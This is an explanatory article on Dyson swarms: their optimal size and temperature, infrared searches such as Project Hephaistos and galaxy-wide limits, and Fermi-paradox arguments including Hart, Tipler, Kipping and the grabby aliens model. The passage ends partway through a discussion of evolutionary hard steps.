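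A complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would block Earth's sunlight. The builders could leave a gap for it, which at Mercury's distance could be a band covering less than 1% of the sphere. But if the swarm radiated heat equally in all directions, Earth would receive that heat as well as the sunlight, for a total of roughly twice as much energy as it gets now. The builders would have to point the radiators away from Earth's orbit or shade the planet.

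A species that still lived on planets would have good reason to stop building early, though one that no longer did might not care. Even Peters's partial swarm would still supply some 800 billion times the power that humanity used in 2018.

### Small and hot, or large and cool

The best distance for a swarm depends on whether its builders are short of material or of energy. A sphere close to its star needs less material but runs hotter, and hotter machines get less work out of the same light. Wright's 2023 paper works out the limits. If the star has radius R\* and surface temperature T\*, a sphere of radius R has the temperature

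T = T\* × √(R\*/R),

and the share of starlight that it can turn into work is at most 1 − T/T\*. (At Earth's distance the sphere is hotter than Earth because, as *Dyson Spheres around White Dwarfs* (2015) explains, Earth radiates from four times the area that catches sunlight, while for the sphere the two areas are equal.)

A lower temperature helps more if the sphere is built for computing, because erasing a bit takes less energy when the computer is colder. The number of computations per second is proportional to √(R/R\*) − 1. The table applies these formulas to the Sun.

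| Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Temperature | Area (first row = 1) | Maximum share of light turned into work | Computing (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,240 K | 1 | 78% | 1 |
| 0.39 | 630 K | 15 | 89% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 390 K | 100 | 93% | 3.8 |
| 10 | 125 K | 10,000 | 98% | 12.5 |

Moving the sphere from a tenth of Earth's distance out to Earth's distance takes 100 times as much collector area, but the sphere then does only about a fifth more work, or just under four times as much computing. Wright therefore concludes that the best use of a given mass is generally a very small, hot sphere. Taken to its limit, the formula for work puts the sphere at only 1.6 times the Sun's radius, where it would be about 4,600 kelvin, hotter than any known solid can survive. In practice, the best distance depends on how much heat the machinery can stand. Peters's solar cells would be at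 most 25% efficient at Earth's distance, so he places them farther out, where they would be cooler.

The same reasoning shows why nested shells, as in Bradbury's Matrioshka brains, do little for computing. The total number of computations depends on the temperatures of the incoming starlight and the outgoing heat, so the outer shell alone could do all the computing that the nested shells do together. Wright also finds little or no advantage for work that leaves the sphere, such as sending a radio beam. Nesting could help with farming or manufacturing, because an outer layer could run on the inner layer's waste heat, but it would need far more material. A second layer at Earth's distance would have 100 times the area of a first layer at a tenth of that distance, and would yield slightly less work.

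### Whether to build the next one

Wright's 2023 paper suggests that a swarm could grow gradually as a species spreads into space, rather than being built as a single project. At each stage, its builders would have to decide whether another collector is worth having, and the answer could change as the swarm grows.

Shading is one reason each new collector yields less power than the last. If collectors lie at random positions and their total area is τ times the area of the sphere, they catch a share 1 − e^(−τ) of the starlight. When τ is 1, they catch 63%, and a new collector receives on average 37% as much light as the first. When τ is 3, they catch 95%, and a new collector receives 5% as much. Careful placement would reduce the overlap, but Wright expects the collectors in a complete sphere to have a total area several times that of the sphere.

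Shade from other collectors would not by itself stop builders who wanted as much energy as possible until they had nearly enclosed their star. If a collector lasts 100 years and, when unshaded, produces the energy used to build it in four months, new collectors keep producing more energy than their construction uses until the swarm catches about 99.6% of the star's light.

Collisions and heat could stop them sooner. Each new collector would be another object for the others to avoid. If the collectors followed random, unsteered orbits, doubling their number would double each one's risk of collision and quadruple the total number of collisions. Each collector would also add to the heat reaching the home planet. Its owner would bear only a small part of the added risk and heat, so independent owners might build more collectors than would be good for them as a group, unless some authority set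 a limit.

A society could improve efficiency instead of building more collectors. At Earth's distance, raising a collector's efficiency from 20% to the theoretical 93% would provide nearly five times as much power from the same sunlight. More efficient computers could save far more. If a computer used a million times the minimum energy per bit, reducing its use to that minimum would allow as much computing as building a million times as many collectors. These improvements would eventually reach their limits, and a society that always wanted more computing would then have to gather more energy.

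Fusion is most attractive far from the star. At Neptune's distance, sunlight is 900 times weaker than at Earth's, and a collector would yield about 0.3 watts per square metre. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a kilogram of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, releases 3.4 × 10¹⁴ joules when it fuses. A one-kilogram collector at Earth's distance would take 39,000 years to deliver that much, though a reactor would also need a lot of machinery. Jupiter does not hold enough hydrogen to match the Sun's whole output for billions of years, but fusion could make most of a swarm unnecessary for a species that needed less energy.

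Cheap construction removes one reason to stop building, but even a collector that costs almost nothing is not worth having if nobody wants its power or if it makes the home planet too hot.

Self-copying factories complicate the idea that a society would decide at each step whether to keep building. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, the collectors would go from catching 1% of the Sun's light to nearly all of it in about three and a half years. A society that wanted only part of the light would have to choose a limit in advance and make sure the machines stopped there. If it chose 1%, with collectors that were 20% efficient, it would still have 40 billion times the power humanity used in 2018.

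## What searches for waste heat have found

Astronomers have looked for waste heat from millions of stars and galaxies and have not confirmed a single Dyson sphere. In 2024 a search of about 5 million stars produced seven candidates. In July 2026 the team reported that James Webb Space Telescope observations had traced the heat of two of them to distant galaxies behind the stars, and most of the others probably have the same explanation. These searches are strong evidence against large, warm swarms in the places they covered, but much weaker evidence against swarms that catch a few percent of the light, radiate at very low temperatures or lie among thick dust.

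### Stars that glow too brightly in the infrared

A swarm that catches even a small share of a star's light should stand out in infrared, because ordinary stars give off little of it. At a wavelength of 12 micrometres, a swarm at 300 kelvin that caught 1% of the Sun's light would be about six times as bright as the Sun. But dust can produce a similar signal, because it also absorbs starlight and radiates it as heat. Dust surrounds many young stars, dying stars and stars whose planets or asteroids have collided.

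Richard Carrigan, a physicist at Fermilab, published the best-known early search in 2009. He used data from IRAS, a satellite that surveyed 96% of the sky in 1983 and recorded about 250,000 infrared sources. IRAS also measured spectra for some of the brighter sources, and Carrigan searched these spectra for the smooth glow of an object at 100 to 600 kelvin. After he removed sources that resembled dusty stars, only a few candidates remained, all of them doubtful.

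Carrigan could have found a complete sphere around a star like the Sun out to about 1,000 light-years, a region with roughly a million such stars. That distance is proportional to the square root of the sphere's luminosity, so he could have found one around a red dwarf with 3% of the Sun's output only within about 170 light-years.

Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, has searched many more stars. In 2024 Matías Suazo, Erik Zackrisson and colleagues combined three surveys: Gaia in visible light, 2MASS in the near infrared, and WISE, a satellite that mapped the sky at four infrared wavelengths up to 22 micrometres. This gave them about 5 million stars within 1,000 light-years. They compared these with models of a star surrounded by a swarm, and discarded those that looked young or had another natural explanation. Seven red dwarfs remained. Each looked normal at WISE's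 two shorter wavelengths but too bright at 12 and 22 micrometres. In the best-fitting models, the swarms had temperatures of 100 to 275 kelvin and caught 7% to 17% of the starlight.

Dust around the stars did not explain this well. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined the seven stars and three similar ones, and found masses, sizes and temperatures that are normal for mature red dwarfs. Of the five stars whose spectra they took, four lacked the red hydrogen light that gas gives off as it falls onto a young star, and the fifth gave off only a little, which magnetic activity can explain. Collisions between planets can also surround an older star with dust, but Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also titled *Project Hephaistos*, point out that the only red dwarfs known to have so much collision dust do give off the hydrogen light. Any dust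 discs responsible would have to be of a kind that nobody had seen around a red dwarf.

### How a galaxy imitates a swarm

WISE images blur a point of light over about 6 arcseconds at wavelengths of 12 micrometres and 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). If a galaxy lies within a few arcseconds of a star in the sky, the two merge into one source.

Most background galaxies would be noticeable in visible light, but a hot dust-obscured galaxy might not be. At its centre, matter falling into a giant black hole shines intensely, but thick dust absorbs the light and radiates it in the infrared. The galaxy therefore adds very little light at the wavelengths where a red dwarf is bright, but much more at those where the dwarf is faint. Their combined light looks like that of a normal star with a swarm at 100 to 300 kelvin. A background galaxy also stands out more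 against a dim star than a bright one, which may help explain why all the candidates are red dwarfs.

Suazo and colleagues had considered this explanation and concluded that it could account for only a minority of their candidates. They estimated a chance of about 1.2 in 100,000 that a suitable galaxy lay within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star. They applied this chance to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres, which gives two or three such alignments.

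Zackrisson and colleagues explain that the calculation should have started from all 5 million stars, since some of the 200,000 may have been bright enough for WISE to detect only because a galaxy lay behind them. That gives about 60 cases. This figure is too high, because many of those galaxies would also show up in visible light, and the search would have rejected their stars.

The true number depends on how common very red, faint galaxies are. They could account for all seven candidates only if there were at least one in every two square degrees of sky. Astronomers have counted only about one hot dust-obscured galaxy per 30 square degrees, but those counts cover galaxies brighter than the ones needed to explain most of the candidates. Fainter ones are more common, perhaps common enough to explain all seven.

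### What the Webb telescope saw

Webb observed candidates D and E in July and September 2025. Its images, far sharper than those from WISE, show a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. Candidate D's star supplies about 80% of the combined light at 5.6 micrometres, 10% at 10 micrometres and 2% at 15 micrometres. For candidate E, the star's shares at the same wavelengths are about 80%, 20% and 10%.

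Spectra confirmed that the infrared sources lie far outside the Milky Way. Light from the source behind D has travelled for about 7 billion years, and light from the one behind E for more than 4 billion. The galaxy behind D closely resembles a hot dust-obscured galaxy. The one behind E is probably a dusty galaxy that is forming stars rapidly, so the look-alikes are not all of one type.

The position of the heat alone rules out the swarms that Suazo and colleagues had inferred. A swarm at about 180 kelvin would orbit either star no farther out than Earth orbits the Sun, and would measure less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, too small for Webb to separate from the star. One arcsecond at these distances is more than 200 times the distance between Earth and the Sun, so the heat cannot come from a dust disc close to the star either.

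A much smaller swarm could still be there. At 10 and 15 micrometres, candidate E's star overlaps a bright patch of the galaxy, and Webb could measure the star separately only at 5.6 micrometres, where a swarm at 180 kelvin would emit very little. But no evidence remains that either star has a swarm.

### Where the other candidates stand

In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) used existing data to look for galaxies behind the other stars. They checked whether the infrared light was centred away from the star and searched deeper images and radio surveys for faint objects nearby. The table combines their findings with the Webb results and the swarms that the Hephaistos team had fitted to each star.

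| Candidate | Distance (light-years) | Fitted swarm: temperature and share of starlight | Evidence for a background galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 466 | 138 K, 8% | Suggestive: radio source about 1.3 arcseconds away |
| B | 690 | 275 K, 7% | Strong: infrared centre matches a radio source |
| C | 716 | 187 K, 14% | Strong: infrared centre matches a probable galaxy |
| D | 690 | 178 K, 16% | Confirmed by Webb |
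| E | 896 | 180 K, 8% | Confirmed by Webb |
| F | 864 | 176 K, 17% | None found |
| G | 815 | 100 K, 13% | Confirmed by radio telescopes |
| H | 882 | 130 K, 10% | Ambiguous: faint object nearby |
| I | 552 | 99 K, 15% | None found |
| J | 940 | 114 K, 6% | Ambiguous: two faint objects nearby |

Candidate G was the first to be ruled out. In 2025 Ren, Garrett and a colleague used networks of radio telescopes to show that a galaxy with an active black hole lies more than 5 arcseconds from the star and produces most of the light at 12 and 22 micrometres.

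The case against C depends on two observations together. Its infrared centre at 12 micrometres is only 0.4 arcseconds from a faint object that a survey catalogue lists as a probable galaxy, and 3.8 arcseconds from the star. The shift from the star is weaker evidence, because WISE locates faint sources so poorly that about a third of comparable red dwarfs would show one at least that large. For H and J, the nearby objects are about 3 arcseconds or more from the infrared centre, so they are much less convincing matches.

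F and I are the only candidates without a plausible galaxy, but archival data are a weak test for one. Ren and colleagues also found no clear sign of a galaxy affecting D or E, and Webb later found one near each star. The lack of a radio source near most candidates is also weak evidence against a galaxy, because radio surveys have detected only 12 of the 144 known hot dust-obscured galaxies.

The evidence for H, I and J was weaker from the beginning because all three had failed the 2024 search's requirement for a clear infrared signal. Korn and colleagues included them because they could obtain the spectra with little extra telescope time. The team now considers background galaxies the leading explanation for all ten stars. Webb's programme also includes A, but not F or I.

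### Searching whole galaxies

A single measurement of a galaxy covers billions of stars, but it can detect a civilization only if swarms catch a noticeable share of the galaxy's light.

Roger Griffith, Wright and colleagues published the first large search of this kind in 2015, using WISE data on about 100,000 galaxies. They found no galaxies in which swarms could be turning more than 85% of the starlight into mid-infrared heat, and 50 in which the share could be more than 50%. Those 50 include well-known dusty galaxies that are forming stars rapidly, so they are weak candidates. The search relied on infrared colours, and a galaxy with half its starlight captured can have the same colours as a dusty galaxy or one with an active black hole. The search could not have distinguished galaxies whose swarms caught 20% or 30% of the light from these natural sources.

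In January 2026 Huang and colleagues published much lower figures for about 20,000 nearby galaxies. They treated all the light that WISE recorded at 12 and 22 micrometres as possible waste heat, without subtracting anything for stars or dust. The resulting upper limit on waste heat does not depend on a model of the galaxy's dust. They concluded that swarms at 150 to 600 kelvin catch less than 1.7% to 2.9% of the starlight.

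Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The G Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, object that these percentages do not describe individual galaxies. Huang and colleagues divided a typical upper limit on waste heat for the sample by the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way. They also excluded galaxies whose infrared colours suggested an active black hole or a burst of star formation, and a galaxy full of swarms could have the same colours. The objection is sound, but it does not affect the upper limits in watts. The low percentages are best read as applying to typical quiet galaxies.

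### Fitting a covering fraction

Curtis and colleagues instead estimated the covering fraction of each of 129 nearby galaxies. They used brightness measurements in 24 bands, from the ultraviolet to a wavelength of 24 micrometres. For each galaxy they built a model from stars of different ages, dust, and hot material around a central black hole, then added a swarm with an unknown covering fraction α and temperature T. If the stars emit a total power L, the light that leaves them becomes

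(1 − α) × starlight + αL × b(T),

where b(T) is the spectrum of a perfect emitter at temperature T, scaled so that its total is 1. The swarm therefore radiates exactly as much power as it absorbs.

A galaxy with a quarter of its starlight captured looks in visible light much like one with a quarter fewer stars, so dimming alone does not reveal a swarm. But the galaxy's ultraviolet and visible light indicate how much dust it has and how strongly its stars heat that dust. A swarm shows up as infrared light beyond what the stars, dust and black hole can supply.

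Adding a swarm gives the model two more adjustable numbers, which nearly always improves the fit a little. Curtis and colleagues therefore scored the model's fit to each galaxy with and without a swarm, and deducted about 6.4 points for the extra numbers. They counted a detection only if the model with a swarm still scored more than 8 points higher.

To test what this procedure could detect, they added artificial swarms at 300 kelvin to the data for all 129 galaxies, with covering fractions from 0 to 50%, and analysed the resulting 1,419 cases as if they were real. In elliptical galaxies, which mostly have old stars and little dust, the method found about half the swarms that caught 4% to 5% of the light. In spiral galaxies, where dust and young stars produce more infrared, swarms had to catch about 20% of the light before the method found half of them. It produced no false positives.

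None of the real galaxies had a detectable swarm. The model without a swarm scored better for every galaxy, and the smallest margin was 2.2 points, for the merging pair Markarian 273. In quiet galaxies without a dominant active black hole, the median upper limit on the covering fraction was 0.3%. This limit is below the 4% to 5% needed for a detection because data can rule out a larger swarm without being good enough to prove that a small one exists.

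The method is weakest in galaxies where dust surrounds an active black hole. In the most difficult cases, swarms could be catching 50% to 70% of the starlight and still fit the data. In the nearby galaxy M77, Curtis and colleagues' model with a swarm fitted nearly all the black hole's infrared glow as heat from collectors catching 18% of the starlight. When they left out the centre of the galaxy, the estimate fell to 10% and was consistent with zero, given its uncertainty. The estimate should fall if the heat came from the black hole, since swarms throughout a galaxy should be spread out like its stars.

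Spectra could help test a future candidate, because dust between the stars reddens the light of glowing hydrogen gas and swarms around individual stars do not. A galaxy with far too much infrared light but little reddening would be hard to explain with ordinary dust.

### From no detections to a limit

Finding no swarms in a sample of galaxies limits how common they can be. If a share f of galaxies have swarms that the search would certainly detect, the chance of finding none among N galaxies is (1 − f)^N. This falls to 5% when f is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A search with no detections can therefore rule out any share larger than about 3/N with 95% confidence.

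But N must count only the swarms that the search would have found. Curtis and colleagues took that number from the injection tests.

| Share of starlight captured | Artificial swarms found, out of 129 | 3/N | Exact upper limit on the share of galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 15.8% | 14.6% |
| 10% | 28 | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| 25% | 112 | 2.7% | 2.6% |

Fewer than 2.6% of galaxies like these can therefore have swarms at 300 kelvin that capture a quarter of their starlight. The sample consists of bright, well-studied galaxies, so the figure may not hold for galaxies in general. For swarms that capture 5%, the limit is 14.6%. The method would detect such swarms in half the ellipticals that had them but in few of the spirals, so this limit applies to spirals only if swarms are equally common in both types.

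Project Hephaistos's results do not establish that at most 3 in 5 million stars have Dyson swarms. Its selection would have discarded real swarms around stars that looked young, and WISE could not have detected some of the smaller or more distant swarms.

Curtis and colleagues plan to extend their method to about 10 million galaxies, which could greatly lower the limits. But most of those galaxies have measurements in fewer bands. When the researchers repeated their tests with only the bands that wide surveys provide, swarms in elliptical galaxies had to catch three to four times as much light to be detected.

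Even a much larger survey would miss a civilization at a single star. Curtis and colleagues imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy close to ours, using their method to study the Sun's neighbourhood. The smallest patch of sky the astronomer could measure would contain about a thousand stars, and a complete Dyson sphere around the Sun would be at least ten times too faint to notice. For the astronomer to be sure of a detection, humanity would have to enclose the equivalent of every star within about 15 to 30 light-years.

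### Cold swarms and Slysh halos

The searches work best for swarms near room temperature. Curtis and colleagues repeated their injection tests on 15 galaxies with swarms at 100 and 600 kelvin. The change made little difference in the elliptical galaxies. In the dustier galaxies, the method found 80% of the swarms that caught a quarter of the light at 300 kelvin, but almost none at 100 or 600 kelvin until the swarms caught about half the light. A swarm at 100 kelvin resembles cold dust between the stars, and one at 600 kelvin resembles hot dust around a black hole. Below about 25 kelvin, a swarm emits outside all 24 bands, so the fits cannot limit the fraction of light it catches.

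A civilization that used its energy for computing might run its computers cold, because a computer at 30 kelvin could erase ten times as many bits per joule as one at 300 kelvin. A 2026 proposal is to look for cold "Slysh halos" around such civilizations. The halos are named after the Soviet radio astronomer Vyacheslav Slysh. Curtis and colleagues credit him and Dyson with showing that industry in space would give off waste heat as infrared and microwaves.

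A halo at 30 kelvin would radiate most strongly at about 100 micrometres, far beyond the longest wavelength that WISE observed. To radiate the Sun's whole output at that temperature, the halo would need a radius nearly six times Neptune's distance from the Sun. At 1 kilogram per square metre, it would weigh about three times as much as all the Sun's planets combined. If it were made of the lightest film that sunlight would not blow away, it would weigh about as much as Earth. Such a halo therefore makes sense mainly for builders for whom energy is scarcer than material, or who can make very thin radiators.

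In 2016, Brian Lacki searched for the most extreme case, galaxies that a civilization had enclosed completely, so that all their energy left at a temperature just above the roughly 2.7 kelvin of the background radiation. He found no source with the right spectrum in the catalogue from the Planck satellite, which had mapped the whole sky at suitable wavelengths. The search covered about 3 million galaxies, so the 3/N rule puts the share of such galaxies below roughly one in a million. This limit is much stricter than the one from the 129 galaxies, but it applies only to galaxies that are completely enclosed and extremely cold.

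Across a wide range of temperatures between these extremes, a partial swarm could pass for ordinary cold dust. PRIMA, a proposed space telescope, would observe wavelengths from 24 to 261 micrometres and could measure the heat of such swarms directly, but astronomers would still have to distinguish them from the dust that is common at those temperatures. When Curtis and colleagues added existing far-infrared data for one pair of merging galaxies, their model gave the possible swarm a temperature of 53 kelvin, which is normal for dust between the stars.

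## What the absence of visible expanders can show

Nobody from another star has settled on Earth, and astronomers have not confirmed a swarm around any star or in any galaxy. Both facts count against the idea that civilizations are common and usually expand, but we can't tell from either whether civilizations rarely expand or rarely exist. Our own galaxy is a biased sample, because a new species could hardly arise in a region that expanders had already taken over, so distant galaxies offer a fairer test.

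### Hart's settlers and Tipler's machines

*An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (Hart, 1975) sorts the possible explanations for this absence into four groups. Travel between stars might be impossible, extraterrestrials might choose not to come, they might not have had time to get here, or they might have come and left.

Hart rejected all four explanations. A fusion-powered ship could reach a tenth of the speed of light, and stop again, if it set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel. A lack of interest would explain the absence of visitors only if it affected every culture at all times. Hart thought that any civilization that began exploring more than 2 million years ago would have reached us by now. The galaxy is about 5,000 times that age, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if another species had started within the last 2 million years. If visitors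 came 50 million years ago and left, we would still have to explain why nobody had come since and stayed. Hart concluded that we are probably the first civilization in the galaxy, and that searching for radio messages is probably a waste of money.

In 1980 Frank Tipler replaced Hart's settlers with self-replicating probes. Each probe would build copies of itself from a star's asteroids and send the copies to other stars. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* quotes Tipler's assumption that such machines were about a century away and could explore or colonize the galaxy in less than 300 million years. They would not need habitable planets, and only one civilization would have to launch them.

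Tipler defended the idea against his critics in Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a collection of letters from March 1982. The astronomer Frank Drake calculated that launching a probe at a tenth of the speed of light would take as much energy as the United States produced in 100 years. Tipler answered that his probe would travel at only 30 kilometres a second. That is a thousand times slower, so the probe needs a millionth of the kinetic energy. He put the cost at $3 billion to $30 billion, if rocket fuel cost as much as petrol. (At that speed a probe takes 500 million years to get from the centre of the galaxy to its edge, so Tipler's 300 million years is too short, but the galaxy is old enough for either.)

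Drake's main objection was that Tipler was too ready to "assume the possible to be the inevitable". He suspected that other civilizations were living well in their own planetary systems, "in huge numbers", and had better uses for their wealth than a project that would take 100,000 years to produce results. Such civilizations would be compatible with Fact A even if every one of them had enclosed its star. Hart's and Tipler's arguments are about interstellar travel, so they bear on Dyson's claim only if species that use all their star's light also tend to send out ships or probes.

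Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983. According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe*, they argued that no one would build self-replicating probes because the probes, like viruses, could spread out of control and endanger their makers. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had raised a similar worry in the 1982 letters. He wrote that cosmic rays would corrupt the machines' instructions, so a wise society would keep them within a few hundred parsecs (roughly 1,000 light-years) of home.

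This is a good reason for caution, but it explains Fact A only if every society able to build the probes is cautious. Sagan and Newman also suggested that some civilizations might build machines to hunt the probes. Kipping cites a 2019 study by Duncan Forgan, who found that such hunters generally would not reduce the number of probes much.

The evidence is a weaker point in Tipler's argument. Hart had to show only that there are no settlers on Earth, which is obvious, but Tipler had to show that there are no probes anywhere in the solar system. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, accepts Tipler's conclusion but acknowledges that nobody has mapped the solar system well enough to rule out probes. Spacecraft have photographed the Moon sharply enough to show objects half a metre across. To find human-sized artefacts in the asteroid belt, they would need to photograph around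 10,000 asteroids at five times that resolution.

### Two ways to get the same silence

Tipler treated each suitable star system in the galaxy as a trial. If none of about ten billion such systems has produced a civilization that launches probes, the chance that any one system does so is probably no more than about one in ten billion.

That chance is the product of two others:

chance of launching probes = chance that a civilization arises × chance that it launches them.

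Hart and Tipler concluded that civilizations hardly ever arise. In one of the 1982 letters, Michael Gerver, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out that the chance of a civilization expanding could be tiny instead. Humans are reluctant to spend $30 billion on research that will pay off in 20 years, so he could easily believe that the chance of a species spending that much on a 10,000-year project was below one in ten billion. Every habitable planet in the galaxy might then have an intelligent species. It is hard to believe that a choice that depends on taste would be so rare, but the absence of visible expanders cannot rule it out.

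Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, can be used to compare three hypotheses: civilizations are common and usually expand, common but rarely expand, or rare. Each hypothesis starts with a probability assigned before looking at the evidence. The rule multiplies that probability by the chance of finding no visible expanders if the hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The starting probabilities in this table are arbitrary.

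| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of finding nothing | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, usually expand | 40% | 10% | 0.040 | 6% |
| Common, rarely expand | 30% | 99% | 0.297 | 47% |
| Rare | 30% | 100% | 0.300 | 47% |

The hypothesis that civilizations are common and usually expand drops from the most likely of the three to by far the least likely. The other two start equally likely and end almost equally likely, because under both we would expect a search to find nothing. With different starting probabilities, the ratio between these two would still barely change. Someone who began with 45% for "common, rarely expand" and 15% for "rare" would finish with 70% and 24%, still about three to one. We therefore cannot tell from the absence of detections alone whether expansion is rare or civilizations are.

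The 10% in the top row matters most. Curtis and colleagues could have detected swarms that catch a quarter of a galaxy's starlight in 112 of their 129 galaxies. If expanders had filled half of all galaxies with such swarms, the chance of finding none would be one half to the power of 112, which is practically zero. The 10% is therefore the chance that expanders typically use too little energy, or run too cold, for anyone to have noticed them.

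Ivliev expects expansion to be quiet. If so, seeing no frontier is only weak evidence that nobody is expanding. If the chance that expanders are quiet is 50%, the probability of "common, usually expand" falls only from 40% to 25%. If the chance is 90%, the probability falls only to 38%, and the searches are almost no evidence against the hypothesis. Surveying millions more galaxies in the same way would not help much, since the survey would miss quiet expanders in all of them. Searching for colder swarms, or for probes in our own solar system, could help.

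The result is also consistent with Dyson's 1960 claim that any intelligent species will enclose its star. Under the "rare" hypothesis, if there is only one civilization in every thousand galaxies, all of them could build Dyson spheres and we would still expect to see none.

### How few launches would fill the universe

The three inputs to Kipping's model of the whole universe are the start time, the speed, u, and the spawn rate, λ, which is how often a galaxy produces an expansion that never stops. The share of galaxies that expanders have reached by now is

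f = 1 − e^(−X),

where X is the average number of separate expansions that would have had time to reach a given galaxy. An expansion can come from anywhere within a sphere whose radius is proportional to the speed, so X is very nearly proportional to λu³.

Kipping considered two start times. The earlier is 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, because Earth took about that long to produce a technological species. This assumes no delay before the first rocky planets formed. The later, more cautious start time is based on Kepler-444, a star about 11 billion years old with five small planets, which suggests that rocky planets existed by the time the universe was 2.8 billion years old. Adding 4.5 billion years for evolution gives a start time of 7.3 billion years. The table gives the spawn rate that would leave the universe half full today.

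| Speed (speed of light = 1) | Start time after the Big Bang | Spawn rate per galaxy per billion years | Expansions launched so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.3 billion years | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 per 240,000 galaxies |
| 0.1 | 4.5 billion years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 per million galaxies |
| Close to 1 | 4.5 billion years | about 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 per billion galaxies |

The often-quoted "one per million galaxies" is thus a total over the past 9.3 billion years, and the yearly rate is far smaller. Filling 99.9% of the universe rather than half of it takes only ten times as many launches, because X rises from 0.69 to 6.9.

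Like Tipler's limit, Kipping's applies to the number of civilizations multiplied by the fraction that expand. One expansion per million galaxies could mean one civilization per million galaxies, if every civilization expands. It could also mean one civilization per million stars, or about 100,000 in a galaxy like ours, if only one in 100 billion expands.

### Observers only see the gaps

The fact that nobody has overrun Earth does not show that expansions are rarer than these limits. Kipping's expanders stop new observers from arising wherever they spread, so anyone who asks how common expansions are must live in a region they have not reached, however few such regions remain.

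A universe divided into 1,000 regions might have no expanders, or expanders might have taken 999 of the regions. Every new species finds itself in an empty region on either hypothesis. Under what philosophers call the self-sampling assumption, we reason as though we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. We are then certain to find our own region empty on both hypotheses, so by Bayes' rule this observation doesn't change the odds between them.

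A rival principle, the self-indication assumption, favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. If species arise equally often in every open region, the universe without expanders has 1,000 times as many of them, and the odds shift by 1,000 to 1 against the crowded one. But Kipping points out that a universe where expansions start more often is probably also one where species arise more often. He takes the number of observers to be proportional to

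λ × e^(−kλ),

where k depends on the speed and the time available. The first factor counts the species that arise, and the second is the share of space still open to them. The product is largest when kλ = 1, at which point expanders have filled 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the universe. On this view we should expect a universe that is neither empty nor full.

Philosophers have not agreed on which principle is right, so Fact A is poor evidence about how common expanders are in the universe as a whole. It is still good evidence about our own surroundings, because no expansion of the kind Hart described has reached us. The observer effect also disappears if expanders leave inhabited planets alone, as Ivliev expects of quiet probes. New species could then arise inside settled regions and might notice their neighbours, so failing to find any would be ordinary evidence that none are there, and a more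 thorough search would make that evidence stronger.

### Grabby aliens

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) use the observer effect differently. They argue that expanders they call "grabby" civilizations explain why humans have appeared so early in the history of the universe. Grabby civilizations spread at a steady speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and prevent species like ours from arising there.

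The argument begins with the physicist Brandon Carter's 1983 proposal that evolution had to pass through one or two hard steps to produce intelligent life, though later estimates have been higher. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter defines a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time". With n hard steps, the chance that a planet completes them all within time T is proportional to Tⁿ. If there are six, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to complete them.

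About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last 2,000 times as long, so most intelligent species should appear far in the future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of them would arise after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. They propose that we are early because grabby civilizations will take all the space before those later species can arise.

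Hanson and colleagues, like Kipping, need three numbers. They estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history. If hard steps are the only cause of delay, the gaps between them and the time left over at the end should all be about equal on average. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests 12 or 13 steps, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests four. They settle on six. To estimate how often grabby civilizations begin, they treat the present as a typical date for one to start.

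Because we see no expanding civilizations, Hanson and colleagues infer that any that exist spread quickly. Slow expanders would be easy to see, because their territories would usually look much larger than the full Moon. Expanders moving at close to the speed of light would arrive soon after the first light from their territory, so if they had started where we could see them, they would probably be "here now instead of us". Hanson and colleagues conclude that these "grabby" civilizations spread at more than half the speed of light, already hold 40% to 50% of the universe, and could meet our descendants in 200 million to 2 billion years.

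The absence of visible expanders counted against their existence in the Bayesian example, but in the grabby aliens model it only implies that they expand faster. That inference is legitimate once we assume that expanders exist, but it means that the empty sky cannot also be evidence for them. The evidence for grabby aliens is our early arrival, and it depends on the hard steps. Kipping's model needs no hard steps, and its expanders need not look different from a distance, but for the same reason it offers no positive evidence that expanders exist.

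Hanson and colleagues estimate how rare expansion must be if civilizations are common. If grabby civilizations develop from quiet ones, then for us to expect even one other civilization in the whole history of our galaxy, fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations can become grabby. They find this discouraging for human prospects, but a species might stay at home because it prefers to, so the figure is discouraging only for people who want their descendants to spread through the universe.

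### Were the steps hard?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, dispute the premise. They examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are spaced fairly evenly through Earth's history. Mills and colleagues grant that Carter's theory predicts this pattern.

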